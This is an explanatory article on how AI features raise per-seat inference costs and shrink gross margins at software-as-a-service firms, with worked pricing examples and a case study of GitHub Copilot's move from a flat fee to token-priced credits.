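# How AI features raise per-seat costs and reduce gross margins at software-as-a-service firms

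## Why selling one more seat cost software firms almost nothing

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs on servers and customers use over the internet, normally through a web browser and for a subscription. Salesforce sells customer-record software this way, and Asana sells project-tracking software. The usual price has long been a fixed monthly amount per seat, which is a licence for one named user, regardless of what that user did with the software.

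Since about 2023, software-as-a-service vendors have added features that use large AI models to draft text, answer support questions and write code. Each request requires running the model, a process called inference, which uses costly computing. The profit on a fixed-price seat can therefore fall as its user makes more requests. Evidence conflicts on how large this effect is across the industry, and vendors have responded with very different prices. Many had to change their pricing because it was designed for software that cost almost nothing to provide to one more user.

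### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the seat

Business applications are expensive to build because engineers and designers work on them for years. This expense is a fixed cost, meaning the vendor pays the same whether the product has a hundred users or a million. In the year to 31 January 2022, Asana spent $203.1 million on research and development, which was more than half its revenue and about five times what it spent delivering the product to users.

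Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more user or one more request, and shared hosting kept it low. A SaaS vendor normally runs one version of its program for all customers on a pool of servers, often rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon, and keeps each customer's records separate in the database. Opening a page or changing a due date occupies a processor for a fraction of a second, and customers are busy at different hours, so the same servers can serve all of them. Existing servers have room for a new user, and the vendor rents more capacity only after many have joined. According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, hosting costs grew more slowly than the customer base because larger vendors used their servers more fully.

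Under those conditions, a vendor had little reason to track how much each user did. Gupta (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* that under the older pricing model, one more user cost little to serve, so a per-seat charge approximated the value the customer received without any metering. If a seat sells for $30 a month, and hosting costs 10 cents a month for a light user and a dollar for a heavy one, the vendor keeps $29.90 from the light user and $29.00 from the heavy one after hosting. Metering usage, explaining the bill and handling disputes would probably cost more than the 90-cent difference.

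Per-seat pricing also suited buyers, because a manager could work out next year's bill from the staff list. The vendor's revenue rose as the customer hired more people.

### Gross margin, and which costs count

Accountants separate the cost of delivering a product from the cost of inventing and selling it. Cost of revenue, also called cost of goods sold, is what a firm spends to deliver what it has already sold. Asana included fees to outside hosting companies, the pay of operations and support staff, card-processing fees, and a yearly share of the cost of software it had built for its own use. It counted the cost of serving free users as well as paying ones. Two measures follow:

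Gross profit = revenue − cost of revenue

Gross margin = gross profit ÷ revenue × 100

Everything else the firm spends on running itself, chiefly research, selling and administration, is operating expense. It comes out of gross profit. An invented firm with a gross margin of 80% might look like this:

| Line | $ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 20 | 20% |
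| **Gross profit** | **80** | **80%** |
| Sales and marketing | 40 | 40% |
| Research and development | 20 | 20% |
| General and administrative | 10 | 10% |
| **Operating profit** | **10** | **10%** |

This firm charges $30 a month per seat, spends $6 of that on delivery and keeps $24 as gross profit. Adding one more seat costs less than $6, because that average includes the salaries of people the firm would employ anyway, such as the head of support.

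The effect of adding AI on the firm's gross profit depends on whether customers pay for it. In a CloudZero example with the same starting revenue and cost of revenue, customers begin using AI features that cost $8 million a year to run, and prices don't change. Cost of revenue rises to $28 million and gross margin falls to 72%. If the firm instead sells an AI add-on for $10 million that costs $5 million to deliver, revenue rises to $110 million and cost of revenue to $25 million. Gross profit rises from $80 million to $85 million, but gross margin still falls, to about 77%. Because gross margin can fall whether gross profit rises or falls, a reader of a company's accounts needs both figures to know which has happened.

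Gross margin also depends on which AI costs the firm counts as cost of revenue. CloudZero classifies a cost by who triggers it. If customers trigger it by using the product, it belongs in cost of revenue, as hosting does. This covers payments to a model developer for answering customers' requests, the machines a firm rents to run a model itself, and the databases that fetch documents for the model to read. If employees trigger the cost, it is an operating expense. A support-software firm might pay the same developer for a model that answers its customers' queries and for one that helps its own programmers, but only the first bill counts against gross margin. Training a model for a future feature is also an operating expense because, as with other development work, the firm pays for it before it has anything to deliver.

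Some costs are harder to classify, such as the repeated tests firms run to check that AI features still work properly. CloudZero describes an emerging practice of treating tests of features already on sale as cost of revenue, though it concedes that this is debatable. Firms can also easily misclassify AI computing bought through a cloud provider, because it appears on the same invoice as ordinary servers. If the firm in the table spent $5 million on customers' AI use and recorded it as research, it would report a gross margin of 80% instead of the true 75%, though its operating profit would be the same.

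### What it cost to serve customers before generative AI

Marginal cost was never zero. Results from Asana, Salesforce and HubSpot (2022), which sells marketing and sales software, give a rough idea of its size in 2021 and early 2022, before generative AI reached most business software. The last column shows the year-over-year increase in cost divided by the increase in revenue.

| Firm and period | Revenue, $ million | Cost of revenue, $ million | Gross margin | Added cost per added dollar of revenue |
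|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, year to January 2022 | 378.4 | 38.9 | 90% | 7 cents |
| Salesforce, subscription and support, quarter to July 2021 | 5,914 | 1,146 | 81% | 12 cents |
| HubSpot, subscriptions, 2021 | 1,258.3 | 211.1 | 83% | 20 cents |

That column is only a rough guide to marginal cost. Asana's revenue grew partly because customers moved to more expensive plans, which adds revenue at almost no cost, so its 7 cents probably understates the cost of another seat. If a vendor hires support staff ahead of growth, its figure will overstate that cost. Even so, a range of 7 to 20 cents is wide for three firms that sold similar subscriptions.

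Hosting made up only $2.3 million of the $10.2 million that Asana added to its cost of revenue, or about a cent and a half for each extra dollar of revenue. The largest item was Asana's own staff, at $3.3 million. Card-processing fees added $1.8 million, and most of the rest went on overheads and outside support contractors. Staff costs depend on when a vendor decides to hire, so they don't rise each time somebody opens a page.

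Growth did not always improve the margin. Asana's margin rose from 86% to 90% in two years, which the company credited to economies of scale and better management of its hosting. But HubSpot's margin on subscriptions fell from about 85% to 83% in 2021, because its subscription costs rose by 62% while its subscription revenue rose by 48%.

In its 2022 financial year, Salesforce's cost of revenue rose from $5.43 billion to $7 billion, or 27% of revenue, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Salesforce increases data center spend in 2021/22*. Much of the increase came from staff and absorbing acquired companies, but $284 million came from delivering the service, mainly from adding data-centre capacity.

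That 27% implies a gross margin of 73% for the whole company. The table's 81% is higher mostly because it leaves out the consulting Salesforce sells to help customers set up its software. In the quarter to July 2021, Salesforce took in $426 million for these services and spent $467 million providing them. Its gross margin that quarter was 81% without the services and 75% with them. Two software firms' margins are comparable only if both figures cover the same things.

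At least one large vendor whose customers used a lot of computing was charging by usage well before generative AI. Snowflake stores and analyses large amounts of data, and its customers pay with credits that they use up as they run queries. In the last quarter of its 2022 financial year, its product gross margin was 72%, or 75% on an adjusted measure that excludes items such as share-based pay. One firm's quarter cannot establish a rule, but it suggests that per-seat pricing was a convenience for products that were cheap to run, and that a software company could already do well on a lower margin when its price followed its costs.

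### What a margin of 80% paid for

In *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, Nicolo (2026) puts traditional software gross margins at 75 to 85% and links them to how software firms grew. Customers cost little to serve once they had signed up, so a vendor could spend heavily to win them and recover the money over the years they stayed.

Suppose two vendors each charge $30 a month for a seat and spend $480 on advertising and sales commission to win it. The first has a gross margin of 80%, so it earns $24 a month from the seat and recovers the $480 in 20 months. The second has a margin of 50%, so it earns $15 a month and needs 32 months. If customers typically leave after two and a half years, the first vendor makes $240 on the seat and the second loses $30.

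Because an extra seat cost little to serve, Asana could spend heavily on sales. In the year to January 2022, it spent $282.9 million on sales and marketing, equal to 75% of revenue, and made an operating loss of $265.2 million. Sales and marketing spending grew by $106.4 million that year, ten times the growth in cost of revenue. The spending was defensible because customers who had been paying a year earlier were now spending over 20% more in total, even after subtracting those who had left or cut back. Asana told investors to expect research, selling and administrative costs to fall as a share of revenue while gross margin stayed roughly the same, so under that plan growth alone would end the losses.

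High valuations rested on the same expectation. Many fast-growing software firms had no profit to value, so investors commonly priced them as a multiple of revenue. A dollar of revenue is worth more to shareholders if 80 cents remain after the cost of delivering the service than if 50 cents do, provided the firm eventually stops spending that money on growth. Asana was unprofitable despite a gross margin of 90%, and investors can't tell from gross margin whether customers would keep paying once a firm reduced its sales effort.

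A cost that rises with every use upsets this plan at its base, because growth no longer shrinks it relative to revenue.

### Forms of price

Vendors have responded with a handful of pricing forms, which they often combine:

- A flat fee is a price that does not depend on how much the customer uses.
- A premium tier is a dearer subscription plan that includes the AI features, sold alongside a cheaper one that lacks them or limits them.
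- An allowance with overage is an amount of AI use included in the subscription, with a separate charge for anything beyond it.
- AI credits are a vendor's own units of prepaid or included AI use, which the customer draws down at published rates.
- Pure metering is a charge for each unit consumed, such as the token, the fragment of text (roughly a short word or part of one) by which model developers measure use.
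- Outcome-based pricing is a charge that falls due only when the AI delivers a defined result, such as a support conversation it has resolved.

These pricing models differ mainly in who pays for unusually heavy use. Under a flat fee, the vendor does. Pure metering passes the cost to the customer, who loses the predictable bill that made per-seat pricing attractive. With an allowance, the vendor covers use up to a threshold it chooses, and the customer pays for the rest. Outcome-based pricing carries a different risk for the vendor, which pays for the computing behind every failed attempt but collects nothing for it.

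Of the six, credits have the least consistent meaning. Gupta, who works at the payments company Stripe but did the research independently, classified public pricing pages in September 2026 and found that vendors use the word for three things: a balance the customer buys in advance, a quantity bundled into a subscription, and a vendor's unit for computing capacity.

On the same pages, 16 of the 29 AI-native products (those built around a model from the start) with public prices combined a flat subscription with a cap on use. Established vendors in the sample had mostly kept per-seat pricing and added a charge for usage. These findings are somewhat tentative, because another 23 AI-native products published no prices, and a second person who categorized a sample of 11 products agreed with Gupta on 8.

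## How an AI feature adds a cost to each seat

Before choosing among these prices, a vendor needs to know what its AI features cost to run. Many software firms rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay by the token, so they can work out the cost of a seat from the developer's price list.

### The cost of one request

Developers charge one price for the tokens a model reads, called input, and a higher one for the tokens it writes, called output. They discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed and the developer has kept ready for reuse, such as the instructions a vendor attaches to every question. OpenAI multiplies each kind of token by its own rate and adds the results:

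Cost of a request = (uncached input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave these prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Input stored in the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
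| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 10.00 | 40.00 |

Storing text for later reuse costs 25% more than reading it once. At these prices, Anthropic keeps the text for five minutes and OpenAI for 30.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in a project-tracking program which tasks are late. The question is a few words long, but the vendor adds instructions and project records that bring the input to 10,000 tokens, and the answer takes 500. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the input costs 2 cents and the output half a cent, for a total of 2.5 cents. If 9,000 of the input tokens were already in the cache, the total would drop to about 0.8 cents. At 2.5 cents each, four questions cost 10 cents, as much as hosting a light user for a month in the earlier example.

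A vendor's bill can differ from the list price. Anthropic may give large buyers a discount, and both developers add 10% if a customer requires its data to be processed in a particular region. Each web search costs another cent.

The kind of feature affects cost more than any of these adjustments. SaaStr, a media and events company for software founders, released two AI tools. A calculator that estimates a start-up's value ran more than 275,000 times for under $50, or about 0.02 cents a use. A tool that analyses pitch decks, the slides founders show to investors, cost about 20 cents a use, a thousand times as much.

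### Why agents cost more than chat

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many model calls and tool uses in sequence. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software normally sends it the whole history each time, including the task, the earlier steps and any web pages or files the agent has opened. This text, called the context, gets longer as the agent works.

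If the context starts at *c* tokens and grows by *d* tokens per step, the first call reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d* and the third *c* + 2*d*. Over *n* steps the model reads:

Total input tokens = *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because at each step the agent rereads every page it opened earlier.

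Take an agent that researches a question on the web. Anthropic's descriptions of its browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request, so with instructions and the task itself a starting context of 10,000 is realistic. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens. If the model also writes 500 tokens at each step, the context grows by 3,000. In 30 steps the model reads 300,000 + 1,305,000 = 1,605,000 input tokens, although the context is never longer than 97,000. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 the run costs:

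| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the full price | 1,605,000 tokens, $3.21 | none |
| Input stored in the cache | none | 97,000 tokens, $0.24 |
| Input read from the cache | none | 1,508,000 tokens, $0.15 |
| Output | 15,000 tokens, $0.15 | 15,000 tokens, $0.15 |
| **Total** | **$3.36** | **$0.54** |

The second column assumes that each call comes within five minutes of the last, before the cache expires. Caching cuts the cost by 84%, but the run still costs about 22 times as much as the 2.5-cent question. Doubling the run to 60 steps multiplies the cost by 3.6 without caching, to $12.12, and by 2.5 with it, to $1.34.

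Real runs are less regular than the formula. A PDF of a research paper can take up 125,000 tokens. If the agent opened one at its fourth step and carried it through the remaining 26 calls, the cost would rise by $6.50 without caching or 63 cents with it. Some models also cost more per token when the context is long. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple tasks, costs five times as much per token once a request passes 100,000 tokens. This agent would reach that point at step 32. OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra input doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens.

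Caching saves much less when an agent reads little. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running the session. Caching 40,000 of the input tokens lowers the cost to 43 cents. Output is the largest part of that session's cost, whereas the research agent would pass 50,000 input tokens at its fourth step.

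The cost of an AI feature can vary widely from one run to the next. *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem* (Rajaram, 2026) cites an estimate by Vinay Seshadri of the billing company Chargebee that a run for the same user can cost ten times more on one day than on another. A monthly invoice covering all customers hides those differences, so Rajaram advises firms to measure the cost of each run before they set a price.

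### How unevenly users consume

The best measurements cover requests rather than users. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) studied one peak hour of traffic on Microsoft's systems in one region. By input length, about 70% of requests were small, 20% medium and 10% large. The machines handling small requests processed 14 times as many at once, on average, as those handling large ones, so each small request used a much smaller share of an expensive machine. The paper describes requests that need orders of magnitude more computing than the median as a permanent feature of the traffic. One hour of data from one company can't show whether the same few users sent them.

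Gupta also puts the variation in use between customers at orders of magnitude, but did not measure it.

The headline of *The Double Hockey Stick*, a SaaStr article of October 2026, attributes 75% of AI costs to 1% of users. According to Owen (2026), in *What AI usage brakes mean for your SaaS plan*, the article reports not a survey but a session in which Ulrik Lehrskov-Schmidt, who runs the pricing consultancy Willingness to Pay, described his work with clients. Litterst's *Key Takeaways*, a recap of another session with Lehrskov-Schmidt, gives the 75% as the experience of a single unnamed client with a couple of hundred million dollars of yearly subscription revenue, and puts the heavy users at 0.1% of the total rather than 1%.

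The two versions probably describe the same client, but their figures differ widely. If 1% of users cause 75% of the cost, each of them costs about 300 times as much as the average among the rest. If 0.1% do, the ratio is about 3,000. Either version shows that a very small share of users can cause most of the cost, but this client may not be typical, because consultants are likely to choose memorable examples and firms with serious cost problems are more likely to hire a pricing consultant.

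Lehrskov-Schmidt also described a client whose least profitable customer used tokens costing 380 times more than it paid. He estimated that limits on about 4% of users might address 60 to 80% of a company's cost problem.

The "double hockey stick" in the title refers to two curves, one for what each customer costs and one for the value each customer gets. Both may be flat for most customers and rise steeply for a few, but the customers who cost the most are not necessarily those who get the most value. In Litterst's recap, the location-data firm Placer.ai provides customers with about $50,000 of value a week at a cost of $150. Another firm's heaviest user might incur the same cost for work worth almost nothing, and would be unlikely to accept a higher bill.

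Consumer spending is less concentrated than the costs at that one client. ClawBeat's *Few people pay for AI, but those who do spend big* (2026) summarises data that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took from panels of US consumers. The top 1% of spenders paid about $900 a month each and accounted for nearly a fifth of the AI revenue observed. But spending is a poor guide to cost under flat fees, because these data don't distinguish a subscriber who pays $20 and uses $500 of computing from one who pays $20 and uses 50 cents' worth.

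### From the request to the seat

A vendor can turn the cost of requests into the cost of a seat:

AI cost per seat = average requests per seat × average cost per request

The second average has to cover all requests, with each counted once. Averaging each user's average cost per request would usually give too low a figure, because users who make more requests also tend to make more expensive ones.

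Suppose the invented vendor from the previous section, with its $30 seat, $6 of delivery costs and 80% gross margin, adds AI features without changing the price. Its users divide into three groups:

| Users | Share of seats | AI cost per seat | Contribution to the average | Gross profit per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70% | $0.50 | $0.35 | $23.50 |
| Medium | 25% | $6.00 | $1.50 | $18.00 |
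| Heavy | 5% | $80.00 | $4.00 | −$56.00 |
| **All** | **100%** | **$5.85** | **$5.85** | **$18.15** |

Gross margin falls from 80% to 60.5%. The heavy users cause 68% of the AI cost, so this vendor's costs are much less concentrated than those in the SaaStr headline. At the prices above, a light user asks 20 questions a month, a medium user runs the research agent 11 times, and a heavy user runs it about 147 times. The heavy use comes to seven runs each working day, which needn't be abusive.

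The margin on a light user's seat is still 78%, so a vendor that checked only its typical customer would see almost no change. But if the vendor spent $480 on sales to win each seat, as in the previous section's example, it would now need more than 26 months to recover that money instead of 20.

### A surcharge or an allowance

The vendor could add $10 to the price of every seat. Or it could keep the $30 price, include AI use that costs the vendor up to $10, and charge cost plus 20% for any use beyond that. A heavy user who exceeds the allowance by $70 would pay an extra $84, and nobody else would pay extra.

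| Pricing | Average revenue per seat | Average gross profit per seat | Gross margin | Gross profit on a heavy user's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30.00 | $24.00 | 80% | $24 |
| AI included, no price change | $30.00 | $18.15 | 60.5% | −$56 |
| $10 surcharge on every seat | $40.00 | $28.15 | 70.4% | −$46 |
| $10 allowance, then overage | $34.20 | $22.35 | 65.4% | $28 |

The surcharge earns more because light users pay $10 for 50 cents of computing. But the vendor still loses $46 a month on each heavy user, so a larger share of heavy users could undo the gain. The allowance leaves 95% of bills unchanged and makes heavy users the most profitable customers in dollars, though the margin on their seats is only 25% because most of what they pay covers computing.

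All these figures assume that nobody cancels or changes how much they use the feature. That is least likely to hold for heavy users, whose bill rises from $30 to $114. If they all cut their use to fit the allowance, average gross profit would fall to $21.65, but gross margin would rise to 72%. The result of the surcharge depends more on whether light users stay, because they hold 70 of every 100 seats. If 18 of those 70 users cancelled because of the extra $10, the vendor would earn less in total than it would with the allowance.

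### A lower margin without a lower profit

A vendor can also keep AI out of the seat price and resell it for exactly what it costs. Suppose a customer on the $30 seat uses $10 of AI and pays $10 for it:

| | Seat | AI resold at cost | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Cost of revenue | $6 | $10 | $16 |
| **Gross profit** | **$24** | **$0** | **$24** |
| **Gross margin** | **80%** | **0%** | **60%** |

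The reseller's gross margin drops by 20 points, but it still earns $24 a month in gross profit from the seat. The vendor that absorbed the AI cost has almost the same margin, 60.5%, but its gross profit has fallen to $18.15. An investor who valued the reseller at a fixed multiple of revenue would overvalue it, because its revenue has risen by a third while its gross profit has stayed the same.

To get back to an 80% gross margin, the reseller would have to charge $50 for $10 of tokens. Customers who know the developer's list price may refuse. Christina Cacioppo, chief executive of the compliance-software firm Vanta, told Rajaram that customers offered token pricing quickly object that "you've just marked up a Claude token 4X". A markup on tokens also encourages customers to compare the vendor's product with the model itself.

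Vanta pays for the tokens itself and accepts a lower margin to get more customers using its agent. About a quarter use it, and Cacioppo believes that reaching three-quarters would materially improve retention. If she is right, the lower margin can be a sound investment. In the worked example, a customer who would have stayed for 30 months at a monthly gross profit of $24 would have to stay for about 40 months at $18.15 to bring in the same total. Rajaram's article gives no retention figures to test whether customers who use the agent stay longer.

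### Why flat fees attract heavy users

The calculations so far assumed a fixed mix of customers, but price also affects who buys. When a price ignores what each customer costs to serve, the most expensive customers tend to be the most eager to buy, which insurers call adverse selection. Flat fees for AI have the same weakness because customers usually know more than the vendor about how much they plan to use it.

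Suppose a rival of the hypothetical vendor charges $20 a seat and bills all AI use at cost plus 20%. A light user would pay the rival $20.60 a month, a medium user $27.20 and a heavy user $116. Light and medium users would save money by switching to the rival, while the rival's heavy users would save $86 a month by switching to the vendor's $30 flat fee. Even if only half of the vendor's light users left and no new users joined, the average AI cost of its remaining seats would rise from $5.85 to $8.73 and its gross margin would fall to 51%. Raising the flat fee to compensate would give the remaining light users more reason to leave.

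In practice, customers often stay with a product even when another would cost them less. Moving a company's records is a lot of work, and many buyers will pay extra for a predictable bill. Selection should therefore be strongest where switching is easy, as with a coding tool that a programmer can replace in an afternoon.

Flat fees also encourage existing customers to use more, since another request costs them nothing. Before agents, people's working hours limited their use, but one seat can now support work that continues all night. Owen compares a flat fee to an all-you-can-eat buffet, which works because most diners eat a normal amount, and points out that an automated script or agent has no such natural limit.

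*The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, and began billing that use by the token. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The episode shows that a flat fee can fail when subscribers start using automated tools, but not whether these users subscribed in order to run OpenClaw or took it up later. Cherny also cited limited computing capacity, so cost may not have been the only reason for the change.

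A vendor can keep a flat fee and cap heavy use, or start charging for that use. GitHub used to charge the same for a quick chat as for a long autonomous run, but chose to bill for tokens instead.

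## GitHub Copilot: from a flat fee to billing by token

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Its AI assistant, Copilot, began as a tool that suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. It later gained a chat window, and then agents that can work on a project for hours. GitHub first sold Copilot for a flat fee, then with an allowance of requests, and then with an allowance of tokens. In October 2026 it began offering some large customers a plan where they pay only for what they use.

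### A $10 fee and a reported $20 loss

When Copilot went on sale in 2022, an individual paid $10 a month however much they used it. In October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was losing money on the product. The average loss in early 2023 was more than $20 per user per month, and some users cost as much as $80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Lost $20 for Every $10 Copilot AI Subscription*. If every user paid $10, the average user cost Microsoft more than $30 a month to serve.

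The figures came from one unnamed person. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, called the report false and said Copilot was profitable. But Friedman had left in late 2021, before the $10 fee existed, and may not have seen the figures for 2023. Neither he nor the unnamed person provided accounts that an outsider could check.

Some of the average loss came from users who paid nothing, because GitHub gave Copilot free to students and some others. But an average loss above $20 means an average cost above $20 even if nobody paid, so paying users also cost more than their $10 fee unless they were much less active than free users.

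A tiny minority of users could not have caused a loss that large either. If no user cost more than $80, at least one in seven must have cost more than $10 to bring the average above $20. The reported loss, if correct, was therefore spread more widely than the costs at the client in the SaaStr article, where at most 1% of users accounted for three-quarters of the total.

### Premium requests

By 2025 GitHub had limited the use of advanced features. Each plan included a set number of "premium requests" a month, and customers could buy more, according to Licensing School's *GitHub Pre-Purchase Plans*. Copilot Pro+, a new plan for individuals, included 1,500 of them, according to Licensing School's *Updates to the Agent Pre-Purchase Plan*. At the plan's price of $39 a month, that came to 2.6 cents each. GitHub also gave each model a multiplier, so a request to an expensive model used more of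 the allowance. Users who ran out could continue with a cheaper model.

At first, GitHub automatically gave company accounts an overage budget of $0, which blocked further premium requests once the allowance ran out. In August 2025 it introduced a setting for administrators to manage overage instead (*Premium request overage policy is generally available for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2025).

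The weakness of this system was that it counted requests and adjusted for the model used, but did not account for how long the model worked. A session of several hours could therefore cost the user no more than a quick question. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the extra cost, and called the arrangement "no longer sustainable". Because customers had a fixed number of requests, they also had a reason to pack as much work as possible into each one, which made the problem worse.

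In April 2026, GitHub reported that it was now common for a handful of requests to cost more than the plan price. On Pro+, five of these would have used up the $39 meant to cover 1,500 requests.

### Token limits and a pause in sign-ups

GitHub restricted Copilot before it changed the price. On 20 April 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, though the free plan stayed open and existing subscribers could still upgrade. It also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 Pro plan and tightened its usage limits. In the same week, it paused online purchases of the Business plan.

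The limits applied to the tokens used per session and per week, adjusted by the model's multiplier. GitHub had recently added the weekly limit to control long requests running in parallel, which it said led to "prohibitively high costs". A subscriber could reach the weekly limit with premium requests left, and Copilot would then choose the model for the rest of that week. GitHub called the changes disruptive and offered refunds to individuals who cancelled before 20 May.

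GitHub's main stated reason was reliability, since agents were using more computing than it had planned for. A shortage of machines could have forced the same restrictions even if every subscription had been profitable. But the remark about a handful of requests shows that pricing was also a problem. A vendor earning an 80% margin on each new seat would have had good reason to add machines, whereas a new Copilot subscriber who ran agents could use scarce capacity and lose GitHub money.

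### Credits at token prices

On 27 April GitHub announced that it would replace premium requests with GitHub AI Credits, and the change took effect on 1 June. GitHub charges for the tokens in each Copilot request at the model's published prices and converts the total into credits, each worth one cent. Because a credit has a fixed dollar value, customers can check a charge against the model's price list.

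Subscription prices stayed the same, and under the April announcement each subscription included credits equal in value to its price. A $19 Business seat included 1,900 credits, and a $39 Enterprise seat included 3,900. A company could pool its credits across users, so heavy users could use credits their colleagues didn't need. When the pool ran out, the company could pay for more usage at the same rates or stop further usage.

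GitHub stopped letting users who had used up their allowance continue on a cheaper model at its expense. It also began charging for automated code review in minutes on GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs, as well as in credits. Individuals on annual plans kept premium requests until their plans expired, but with higher multipliers.

Code completions, the short suggestions Copilot started with, remained unlimited on paid plans. They made up most of what Copilot did in early 2023, when it was reportedly losing money. GitHub's decision not to meter them suggests they now cost little to provide relative to the subscription price, although the company may also fear losing programmers to a rival that offers them free.

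Administrators could set budgets for the whole company, a department or a single user. A user's budget counted all of that person's use, including credits from the pool. Kruczek (2026), who writes a newsletter series on Microsoft's Copilot products, warns that the budgets do not stop spending by default. An administrator has to turn on the hard stop separately for each limit. The automatic $0 budget had stopped spending, so a company that assumed its own budget would do the same could get an unexpected bill.

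### One session against a $19 allowance

Suppose a developer with a Business seat asks an agent to fix a fault and update the tests. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and makes 100 model calls. Each call adds 1,500 tokens to the context, of which the model writes 500 and the rest comes from files and test results. By the formula in the previous section, the model reads 9,425,000 input tokens in all. If Copilot charges Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the cache never expires, the session costs:

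| | Tokens | Cost | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input stored in the cache | 168,500 | $0.42 | 42 |
| Input read from the cache | 9,256,500 | $0.93 | 93 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.50 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **$1.85** | **185** |

The allowance covers ten of these sessions. A developer who ran one on each of 20 working days would use $36.94 of credits. That would add $17.94 to the $19 if colleagues had no spare credits. On the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2, each session would cost $5.54 and the allowance would cover three.

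Without caching, the Sonnet session would cost $19.35, more than the whole month's allowance. If the developer took a short break to answer a colleague's question when the context had reached 100,000 tokens, and the cache expired, storing the text again would cost 25 cents, compared with one cent to read it from the cache.

Under the old system, the whole session could have used one premium request, or a few on a model with a higher multiplier. The new pricing gives developers a reason to choose a cheaper model and keep the context short, which they previously had only near a limit.

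### What metering did for the margin

Because the allowance equals the seat price, a Business customer's bill follows a simple rule. If the company has *N* seats and uses *U* dollars of tokens at list prices, and it allows overage, then:

Monthly bill = 19*N* or *U*, whichever is larger

The $19 fee is now a minimum charge. GitHub's profit depends on what it pays for the computing behind a dollar of list-price tokens, which isn't public. Microsoft can run OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so the cost for those models is probably less than a dollar. The table uses an assumed cost of 70 cents. For simplicity, it covers a company with one seat and leaves out every cost except AI computing.

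| Use at list prices | AI computing cost | Gross profit under a flat $19 fee | Bill with credits | Gross profit with credits | Gross margin with credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.50 | $15.50 | $19 | $15.50 | 82% |
| $19 | $13.30 | $5.70 | $19 | $5.70 | 30% |
| $100 | $70.00 | −$51.00 | $100 | $30.00 | 30% |

Credits turn losses on heavy users into a profit, but they don't bring back the margins software firms used to earn. Once a customer has used its allowance, GitHub makes 30 cents of gross profit on each further dollar it bills. The 82% margin in the first row comes from credits the customer paid for and never used. As developers hand more work to agents, fewer credits go unused, and the margin moves towards 30% even though gross profit in dollars rises.

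Pooling credits across a team can reduce overage charges because heavy users draw on credits that light users leave unused. Suppose that in a team of ten, eight people use $5 of credits each and two use $60 each. With separate allowances of $19, the two heavy users would owe a total of $82 in overage. With a pool, the team uses $160 of its $190 and owes nothing extra. GitHub therefore collects $82 less for the same computing, perhaps a concession it made to persuade companies to accept metered billing.

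### Larger allowances, some of them temporary

Before the new system started, customers asked whether the included credits would be enough. On 12 May GitHub responded by adding a "flex allotment" to the individual plans and announcing a $100 plan called Max. It had already promised existing business customers larger allowances for June, July and August.

| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance announced in April | Allowance from 1 June |
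|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | not yet on offer | $200 |
| Business | $19 | $19 | $30 until 31 August, then $19 |
| Enterprise | $39 | $39 | $70 until 31 August, then $39 |

A Max subscriber who used all their credits would get $200 of tokens for $100. GitHub would lose money on that subscriber unless its computing cost no more than half the tokens' list price, so the plan depends on either cheap computing or unused credits. GitHub's possible loss is at least limited now, unlike when one request could start a session of any length.

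GitHub can also change the flex allotment. It promised to keep the base credits equal to the subscription price but said the flex allotment would vary with model prices, new models and efficiency gains. Cutting Pro's flex from $5 to nothing would reduce what $10 buys by a third without changing the advertised price.

The end of the summer promotion had a similar effect on businesses. For the developer with one session a day, overage would have been $6.94 in August and $17.94 in September. The total bill for that seat would have risen 42%, even though the seat price and the developer's habits stayed the same.

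On 17 June, GitHub announced in *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) that it was gradually reopening individual sign-ups. It may have paused them again by late August, when ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot*, a page that tracks price changes automatically, listed new Pro, Pro+ and Max subscriptions as paused. This is weak evidence, because the page also gave the wrong price for Pro in one place.

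New business customers paying by card or PayPal had to wait longer, until 1 September, when GitHub started readmitting them. It checked their accounts more strictly and required payment for each seat before its user got access. From 1 October, existing customers who paid the same way also had to pay for seats upfront, and GitHub warned that anyone who exceeded the allowance might have to pay more before continuing. GitHub said the changes would make the service more reliable. They also make it less likely that a customer will run agents for a month without paying and leave GitHub with the computing bill, a risk that older software vendors barely faced.

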